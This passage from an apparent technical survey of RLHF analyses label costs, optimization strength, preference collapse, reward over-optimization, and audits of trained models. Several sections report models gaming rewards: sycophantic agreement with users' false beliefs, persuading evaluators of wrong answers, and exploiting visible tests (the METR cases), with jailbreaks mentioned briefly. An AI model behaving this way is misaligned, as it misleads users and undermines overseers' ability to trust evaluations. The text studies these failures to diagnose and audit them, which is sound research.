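Two stronger requirements would produce a factor of 2^d. One is accuracy in every context when data from one context can't be used to predict preferences in another. Suppose people choose between a short and a detailed answer, and d yes-or-no properties describe the context. If the win rates in the 2^d contexts can be unrelated, the developer has to measure each one separately. If each property instead adds a fixed amount to the reward gap, the developer only has to estimate d weights. The table shows how many labels it takes to estimate the win rate to within 0.01 in every context, with 99.9% confidence. The last column assumes that opinion is close to evenly split and that all contexts are equally common in the data.

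| Properties | Contexts | Labels if contexts are unrelated | Labels if effects add up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 74 million | 0.5 million |
| 20 | 1.0 million | 110 billion | 1.6 million |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 150 trillion | 3 million |

Real preferences probably lie between these extremes. Properties can interact, as when a parent asks about a painkiller for a small child. Adding a weight for every pair of properties brings the total to 465 when d = 30, which is still manageable. But a model that leaves out an important interaction will be wrong wherever that interaction occurs, and more labels won't correct it. The real tradeoff in the trilemma is that generalization makes training feasible but risks errors in unusual contexts.

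The other requirement is protection against an arbitrary adversary. Sahoo and colleagues define robustness over randomly drawn perturbations but then optimize against the worst one, which is a different problem. Testing random perturbations takes little computation. If about 6,900 random draws cause no failure, the developer can be 99.9% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 such perturbations would, whatever d is. But if exactly one of 2³⁰ perturbations causes a failure and nothing distinguishes it from the others, finding it takes about half a billion attempts on average.

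The worst perturbation can be easy to find if the model has a simple structure. When the reward gap is a weighted sum of 30 properties, the most damaging perturbation changes each property in whichever direction lowers the gap, and finding it takes 30 checks. No similar shortcut is guaranteed to work for large neural networks. However, a model that refuses every request would withstand any perturbation, and 38,000 people would be enough to measure its average value. An impossibility proof would therefore also need to require the model to be useful.

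### Reaching agreement among many people

Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, states a different lower bound with explicit assumptions and proofs. N agents, some human and some AI, consider M objectives. Each objective assigns a value between 0 and 1 to every possible state of the world. The agents start with different beliefs and exchange messages until, for every objective, any two of them expect nearly the same value. Their expectations may differ by at most ε, except with probability δ. In some cases, according to the theorem, any way of communicating takes at least on the order of

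M·N²·log(1/ε)

bits. The agents in this theorem are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and receive every message without error. Nayebi reasons that if agreement is costly even for them, real people and AI systems can't do better.

With ten objectives, 1,000 agents and ε = 0.01, the formula gives about 66 million bits, or 66,000 per agent, if the unstated constant is 1. A computer could easily transmit that much, but a person supplying one bit per comparison would have to make about 1,000 times as many comparisons as the median annotator in Community Alignment.

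The N² is the least secure part of the result. An earlier version of Nayebi (2025) proves a bound for two agents and adds it up over all pairs, but one message can inform many agents at once. Suppose each agent knows a private number between 0 and 1, and the objective is the average of these numbers. If each agent announces its number to seven binary digits, everyone can calculate the average to within 0.01. That takes 7 bits per agent, or about 70 for ten objectives, instead of 66,000. Adding up the pairs therefore does not prove that N² is needed, although the example does not refute the theorem, because other cases might still need it.

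The dependence on M seems more secure, since separate objectives can require separate information. The bound grows exponentially only if M does, for instance if each of 2³⁰ contexts has its own objective. Nayebi also proves a bound that grows with the number of states, D, but it covers only agents who first build a common set of beliefs in a particular way and whose messages each shift the evidence by a limited factor. As with the trilemma, the exponential growth comes from treating every context separately.

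Nayebi gives algorithms as well, which prove that agreement is possible. The number of messages they need is at most of order

M·N²·D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²).

For ten agents, one objective and tolerances of 0.1, the second term alone is 10¹¹, while the general lower bound is a few hundred bits, so the communication required could lie almost anywhere between. Nayebi's guarantee is far worse for agents with limited computing power. Two such agents who already share their initial beliefs and accept tolerances of one half could need around 10^(10^13) steps, and the protocol also requires them to be hard to tell apart from perfect reasoners. This figure is an upper limit for one protocol, so it doesn't rule out a much faster method.

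Another theorem shows that agents who learn about each other's beliefs by sampling may need on the order of 1/ν samples to detect that those beliefs differ by a small amount ν. Nayebi makes ν exponentially small in D and concludes that reward hacking, in which a system exploits flaws in its reward, is inevitable in large state spaces. But before the agents learn anything new, a difference of ν changes the expected value of an objective that ranges from 0 to 1 by at most ν. The difference matters only if a very rare state is so harmful that the average is the wrong measure. The theorem is therefore a good reason to look for rare disasters directly, but weaker evidence that reward hacking is inevitable.

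To apply these results to RLHF, Nayebi treats annotators' preferences, ratings and safety flags as the messages, and a consistent reward model as the agreement. But RLHF doesn't require annotators to agree, since a developer can fit a reward to a 70–30 split. The theorem also covers only agents' beliefs about an objective's value. Annotators with different values disagree about how much each objective should count, which the theorem doesn't address.

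Nayebi's remedies are to agree on a small set of values, delegate some decisions, exploit the structure of the task, and focus testing on situations where mistakes would be dangerous. Asking the public to vote on a few dozen rules instead of millions of answers is a similar remedy.

### Weak labels on a few prompts

*Murphys Laws of AI Alignment* (Gaikwad, 2025) considers feedback that is wrong on a small share α of prompts, where the bias has strength ε. Two possible true rewards differ only on those prompts, and choosing the wrong one results in a loss of γ. The paper claims that telling them apart also takes exponentially many labels, unless the developer has a "calibration oracle" that identifies the affected prompts.

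The theorem does not support that claim. It says that after n labels the expected loss is at least

(γ/4)·exp(−n·α·k), where k = 4ε·artanh(2ε) ≈ 8ε² for small ε.

The exponential here describes how quickly the lower bound on the loss shrinks as labels accumulate. To reach a target loss η, the number of labels only has to grow in proportion to log(γ/η)/(αε²), and the paper's bound with the oracle has the same form. If α = 1%, ε = 0.1, γ = 1 and η = 0.01, the lower bound is about 4,000 labels, while the method with the oracle uses up to 23,000. The two bounds therefore don't establish an exponential gap between having the oracle and not having it.

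The paper's description of the bias is also inconsistent with its proofs. Taken literally, its rule for generating labels gives them the same distribution in both possible worlds, so no number of labels could distinguish the two, and knowing where the bias lies wouldn't help without some other source of truth. The proofs instead assume that labels in the affected contexts favour one answer with probability ½ + ε in one world and ½ − ε in the other. The oracle method follows the majority of these labels, which are weak evidence for the right answer rather than systematically misleading.

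Knowing where labels are weak can still save money. The figure of 23,000 counts every prompt drawn, including the 99% that are unaffected. If only labels cost money, a developer with a perfect detector needs just 230 of them. Gaikwad suggests building detectors by looking for large errors on a carefully checked set of labels, or for prompts on which two separately trained reward models disagree. False alarms reduce the saving. Because affected prompts are rare, if a detector catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, only about 15% of the prompts it flags would be affected.

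### What a fixed budget forces developers to give up

None of these results shows that RLHF cannot be representative, robust and affordable at once, but a developer with limited money still has to trade off these goals. Suppose the developer can buy 100,000 independent labels and wants to estimate what share of people prefer one kind of answer to another. The table gives the margin of error at 95% confidence for a nearly even split.

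| What the developer estimates | Labels for each estimate | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| The whole population | 100,000 | 0.3 points |
| Each of 100 groups | 1,000 | 3 points |
| Each of 100 groups, under each of 10 kinds of attack | 100 | 10 points |

Requiring training to be both representative and robust multiplies the number of estimates, which leaves fewer labels for each one. A shared reward model can narrow the margins of error, but it may produce larger errors for groups with unusual preferences.

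Robustness and representation can also conflict more directly, because discarding suspicious labels may remove honest minority opinions. Repeating questions would help distinguish careless answers from settled opinions, but it leaves less of the labeling budget for new questions.

A developer can decide which errors matter most before dividing the labels. If 20 of the 1,000 combinations of group and attack could lead to serious harm, giving them half the labels reduces each one's margin of error to 2 points. The other 980 then get about 51 labels each, and their margin rises to 14 points.

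## How training magnifies errors in the aggregate and how to detect them

Strong optimization in RLHF turns small differences in votes into large differences in behaviour. A two-point error that would hardly matter in an opinion poll can therefore determine which answer a model gives.

### From a narrow majority to a near-certain answer

Suppose 60% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B. The fitted reward gap is then ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.405. If the reference policy produces the two answers equally often and the KL penalty coefficient λ is 0.1, the trained policy produces A about 58 times as often as B (exp(0.405/0.1) ≈ 58), or 98% of the time.

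For two answers, the formula for π* reduces to

π*(A)/π*(B) = (π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)) × (p/(1 − p))^(1/λ),

where p is the share of annotators who prefer A. Setting λ to 0.1 therefore raises the odds in the vote to the tenth power. The table shows how often the policy gives A when the reference policy is even.

| Prefer A | λ = 1 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 51% | 52% | 60% | 69% |
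| 52% | 52% | 54% | 69% | 83% |
| 55% | 55% | 60% | 88% | 98% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% | over 99.9% |

Errors do the most damage on close votes. Suppose 51% of users prefer A to B, but only 49% of annotators do. With λ = 0.1, the policy gives A 40% of the time instead of 60%. With λ = 0.01, it gives A 2% of the time instead of 98%. The same two-point error on a 90–10 vote would barely change the policy, which would still give A nearly always. For this reason, Halpern and colleagues warn that aggregation errors that look minor in the reward can still change the policy a great deal.

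The strength of optimization depends on λ relative to the scale of the rewards. Doubling every reward has the same effect as halving λ, so a developer who rescales a reward model without adjusting λ changes how much training magnifies its errors.

### Preference collapse

Even a perfectly accurate reward can produce a policy that ignores many people's preferences. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) traces this to the reference policy and calls the extreme case *preference collapse*. Suppose again that 60% of people prefer A. The table compares a reference policy that gives A and B equally often with one that gives A 1% of the time and B 99%.

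| λ | A's share, even reference | A's share, lopsided reference |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1.5% |
| 0.1 | 98% | 37% |
| 0.08 | 99.4% | 62% |
| 0.05 | over 99.9% | 97% |

With λ = 1, training from the even reference reproduces the vote, but a model trained from the lopsided one almost never gives the answer most people prefer. The lopsided reference needs a λ of about 0.08 to reproduce the vote, and that value nearly eliminates B where the reference is even, so no single λ works for both prompts. Xiao and colleagues show that replacing the KL divergence with other divergences from the same family doesn't remove the problem, and that stopping training early only reduces it.

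Their remedy drops the reference policy from the objective and maximizes

E[r(x, y) − log π(y | x)].

The average of −log π is the policy's entropy, which is higher when the policy spreads its probability more evenly. The best policy is now proportional to exp(r), so with a reward gap of 0.405 it chooses A 60% of the time, whatever the reference policy did. The entropy term must have a weight of exactly 1, because any other weight would magnify or shrink the vote again. Xiao and colleagues intend this only for questions without a single correct answer.

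Applied directly, the method made a small model, OPT-1.3B, produce gibberish. The model's perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely options for each next token, was over 2,300, compared with about 7 after standard RLHF. This is probably because nearly all of the roughly 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token texts are nonsense. Even if each nonsense text scored 100 points below a good answer, making it about 10⁴³ times less likely, together they would still have almost all the probability.

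Xiao and colleagues therefore use the entropy term only for answers to which the reference policy assigns at least a chosen probability, and keep the KL term for the rest. They trained models on Anthropic's HH comparisons and measured how far each model's relative probabilities for two answers diverged from the reward model's preferences. The average divergence fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT-1.3B. For Llama, average answer length rose from 108 to 254 and perplexity from 4.8 to 5.6.

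These figures measure agreement with the reward model, not with people. The target is also flawed because it favors views that can be worded in more ways. If B has ten equally good wordings and A has only one, a policy proportional to exp(r) gives A 13% of the time, although 60% of people prefer A to B.

A reference policy can give one answer a far higher probability than another without neglecting the view in the less probable answer, because it may express that view often in many different wordings, each of them rare. Xiao and colleagues found that one of two sampled answers was often far more probable than the other, and suggest that length may be the cause, since every extra token makes a particular text less probable.

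### When the score rises and quality falls

Because the reward is, in Lambert's words, "at best a proxy objective", optimization can keep raising it while true quality levels off and then falls. Researchers call this *over-optimization*. The arithmetic so far leaves it out by assuming that the reward is accurate for every answer.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect without paying for human labels. They used a reward model with 6 billion parameters from the InstructGPT project, in place of people, to label 100,000 pairs of answers. They trained proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of those pairs. They then optimized a language model against each proxy, using either reinforcement learning or *best-of-n* sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. Finally,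 they scored the results with the large reward model.

The large model's scores rose at first and then fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gain was close to

d(a − b·d) for best-of-n and d(a − b·log d) for reinforcement learning,

where a and b depend on the proxy and the method. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b) and disappears at twice that distance, which is four times the KL divergence. If quality peaked at the best of 19 answers, for example, picking from about 8,000 would be no better than taking one at random. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using results for n up to 1,000, and it then held up in a test with n up to 60,000.

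More comparisons and larger proxies led to better final scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger language model's score peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one's. Adding a KL penalty worked like stopping early and did not improve the quality reached at a given divergence, although Gao and colleagues caution that this may depend on the training settings.

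Simple random noise cannot explain the fall in true quality. If the proxy equals true quality plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, selecting for a high score always improves expected quality, but by less than the score suggests. When the noise has half the variance of true quality, two thirds of the apparent gain is real. A decline requires another kind of error, such as one that grows as answers become more unusual.

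Overoptimization also occurs in training without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning also fits DPO and similar methods, using GPT-4's judgments as a proxy for true quality. Correcting for answer length did not stop the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

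The best recent evidence comes from Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, who used a similar design with newer open models. A 70-billion-parameter reward model labelled up to 300,000 pairs of answers to 1,000 prompts, and the proxies had between 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. The achievable gain was roughly proportional to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. This formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation.

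A simple model explains the logarithm. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers. If the answers' values are independent draws from a normal distribution, the best of 2M lies about √(2·log 2M) standard deviations above the average. Going from 10,000 comparisons to a million raises this maximum only from 4.5 to 5.4. The permitted divergence should therefore also grow slowly, by about 4.6 when the number of comparisons grows a hundredfold. Beyond that, more optimization risks exploiting the proxy's errors. The model assumes that the value of one answer reveals nothing about the value of another, whereas real reward models generalize between similar answers, so these numbers can't be used directly to set the divergence for a particular system.

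In the experiments by Gao and colleagues and by Aouad and colleagues, one model supplied all the labels, so there were no differing preferences to aggregate. Over-optimization can therefore occur without any aggregation problem, and a better voting rule would not prevent it.

### Mistakes that annotators share

A voting rule also can't correct a mistake that most voters make. If every annotator prefers a flattering answer to a correct one, the Borda count, the Copeland rule, Kemeny's rule and a maximal lottery all choose the flattering one, as the unanimity condition requires.

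Adding annotators can make a majority vote less likely to catch an error. Suppose each annotator has a 40% chance of noticing a subtle error, independently of the others. A majority notices it 35% of the time with three annotators, 25% with 11, and 2% with 101.

One important shared mistake is to reward *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to agree with users even when they are wrong. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out when training makes it more common. Let S(y) be 1 if an answer agrees with the user's false belief and 0 if it doesn't. The share of agreeing answers changes by

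Cov(S(y), exp(r(y)/λ)) / E[exp(r(y)/λ)],

with both terms calculated under the reference policy. Training increases sycophancy exactly when agreeing answers tend to have higher values of exp(r/λ).

Suppose the reference policy agrees with a false belief 20% of the time, and 55% of annotators prefer agreement to correction. Agreeing answers then get a reward 0.2 higher than corrections, and with λ = 0.1 their share rises to 65%. If 55% of annotators prefer correction instead, the share falls to 3%. A small majority of annotators can therefore determine whether RLHF increases or reduces sycophancy.

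Comparing average rewards can miss the danger when optimization is strong. In a case adapted from the paper, every correction has a reward of 1, while 99% of agreeing answers have a reward of 0 and 1% have a reward of 3. The average reward is therefore 1 for corrections and 0.03 for agreeing answers. Starting from an even split, the policy agrees 30% of the time at λ = 1. At λ = 0.1, where optimization is stronger, it agrees almost always, because it strongly favors the rare answers with a reward of 3.

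To see how common the bias is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a mistaken suggestion from the user or a challenge to the model's first answer. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers under different instructions. Public reward models trained on human preferences gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts. Picking the highest-scoring answer from a larger sample increased sycophancy on those prompts and reduced it on the others. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model also became more sycophantic after reinforcement learning.

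Tone may explain part of the 30% to 40% figure. The instructions that produced agreement may also have produced more encouraging prose, and the study did not control for length or sentiment. The reward models were also smaller than the ones companies often use.

The best-known case in a deployed product is a GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew in April 2025, which had made the model too agreeable. Shapira and colleagues cite OpenAI's explanation that post-training had given too much weight to short-term preference signals. People who rate an answer as soon as they read it know whether they like it, but may not yet know whether it is right. The case fits the theory, but we can't tell from a company's account of one update how much of the problem came from the raters' bias and how much from the weight OpenAI gave their ratings.

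Annotators may favour agreement because it seems kind, or because they share the user's false belief. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that, if the second reason matters, models trained on ratings from people who wrote the prompts will be more sycophantic than models trained on ratings from independent annotators. Developers could test this by having both groups judge the same answers. The result would bear on the advice to collect feedback from users, which is based on the idea that users know what they meant.

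A model might also learn to make wrong answers convincing. Wen and colleagues reported in 2024 that RLHF made a model better at persuading evaluators without making its answers correct more often. Their evaluators had limited time and the study covered only two kinds of task, so it doesn't show how often this happens in ordinary training.

Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest change to the reward that stops training from increasing sycophancy. The change subtracts a penalty from the reward for answers that agree with a false belief. In the 55% example, the penalty equals the reward gap of 0.2. Applying it requires a program that can detect false beliefs and agreement with them, and training may exploit that program's mistakes. Shapira and colleagues did not test the correction, but they cite earlier work in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy.

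### Failures that are not about aggregation

A failure that would persist even if all annotators had the same, well-informed preferences is not evidence about how RLHF combines votes.

In their 2026 survey, Ulurmak and Kurban describe cases that the research organization METR collected, in which advanced models exploited visible tests or the evaluation software instead of doing the task. They warn that these cases don't show how common such behaviour is. Annotators don't vote on whether code passes a test, and Shapira and colleagues regard a biased reward from an automatic checker as a specification failure, meaning that the checker doesn't measure what its designers wanted. A model can also be jailbroken even when its annotators all agreed that it should refuse. Preference training may contribute to some of these failures, but only an experiment that changes the preference data or the voting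 rule could show that it does.

### Auditing a trained model

An audit can begin with the reward model, which is cheap to test, and end with people judging the finished policy.

Developers should first measure, separately for each group, how well the reward model predicts the choices of annotators left out of training. By the earlier calculation for equally contested pairs, the ceiling on accuracy is about 89% for a group whose members agree 80% of the time and about 77% for one whose members agree 65% of the time. The result is bad if the model falls much further below the ceiling for one group than for the others. Such a gap could come from too little data, harder prompts or preferences that one score can't represent, and this test doesn't show which. A good result doesn't rule out mistakes the annotators share, since a model that perfectly predicts annotators who prefer sycophantic answers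 also passes.

The next test uses contested pairs, where a panel has split fairly evenly between two kinds of answer. The developer samples perhaps 50 answers per prompt from the policy before and after training, and has people sort them by the view they express. If opinion is split 60–40 and the majority's kind of answer goes from half of the samples to nearly all of them, training has magnified the majority's lead. Each group of users should also compare the old and new answers, because the overall win rate can hide a minority's loss. If 80% of users prefer the new answers 60% of the time and the other 20% prefer them only 30% of the time, the overall win rate is still 54%. Neither result shows that the policy is wrong, since near-certainty is desirable when one answer is correct, and a developer may have decided to follow the majority. Repeating the test at an earlier checkpoint or with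 a larger λ shows whether optimization strength is responsible.

To test whether near-duplicates affect the reward model, the developer adds paraphrases of one kind of answer to the comparison data, gives them the original's labels, and refits the model. If unrelated answers change order, the ranking depends on how many versions of an answer the data contain. Halpern and colleagues note that the policy's total probability for all versions of an answer can shift, so the test should measure that too. Scores vary a little between training runs, so the developer also needs to refit the model on unchanged data for comparison. The test does not show which ranking is better, and the original data may be unbalanced even if adding these paraphrases changes nothing.

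The fourth check is to train about five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and compare their scores on answers from the reference policy, a partly trained policy and the final one. Disagreement that grows during training suggests that the policy has moved to answers whose scores the data don't determine. If the gap between two answers typically varies by 0.3 between seeds, then at λ = 0.1 the odds between them vary by a factor of 20. Averaging the models or using the lowest score can reduce over-optimization, according to research that Aouad and colleagues cite. Growing disagreement shows that the reward is an unreliable guide to the final answers, though the answers may still be good. Agreement is only weak evidence that the scores are right, because all five models were trained on the same annotators' judgments and reproduce any mistake those annotators share.

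People who did not label the training data should compare the final policy with several earlier checkpoints, without knowing which is which. If the learned reward keeps rising while the policy's win rate against an earlier checkpoint falls below 50%, the policy is probably over-optimized, and the developer can go back to the checkpoint people liked best. The drop could also mean that the new judges want different things from the original annotators, so some of the original annotators should judge a sample as well.

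A high win rate does not show that the answers are true or good for users, because new judges who spend only a few seconds on each answer may be misled by the same flattery. Experts should therefore check the facts in part of the sample, with enough time and access to sources, and the prompts should include false beliefs that the model ought to correct. If ordinary judges prefer the final policy but the experts find more errors in it, the developer should change how people judge answers before collecting more labels.
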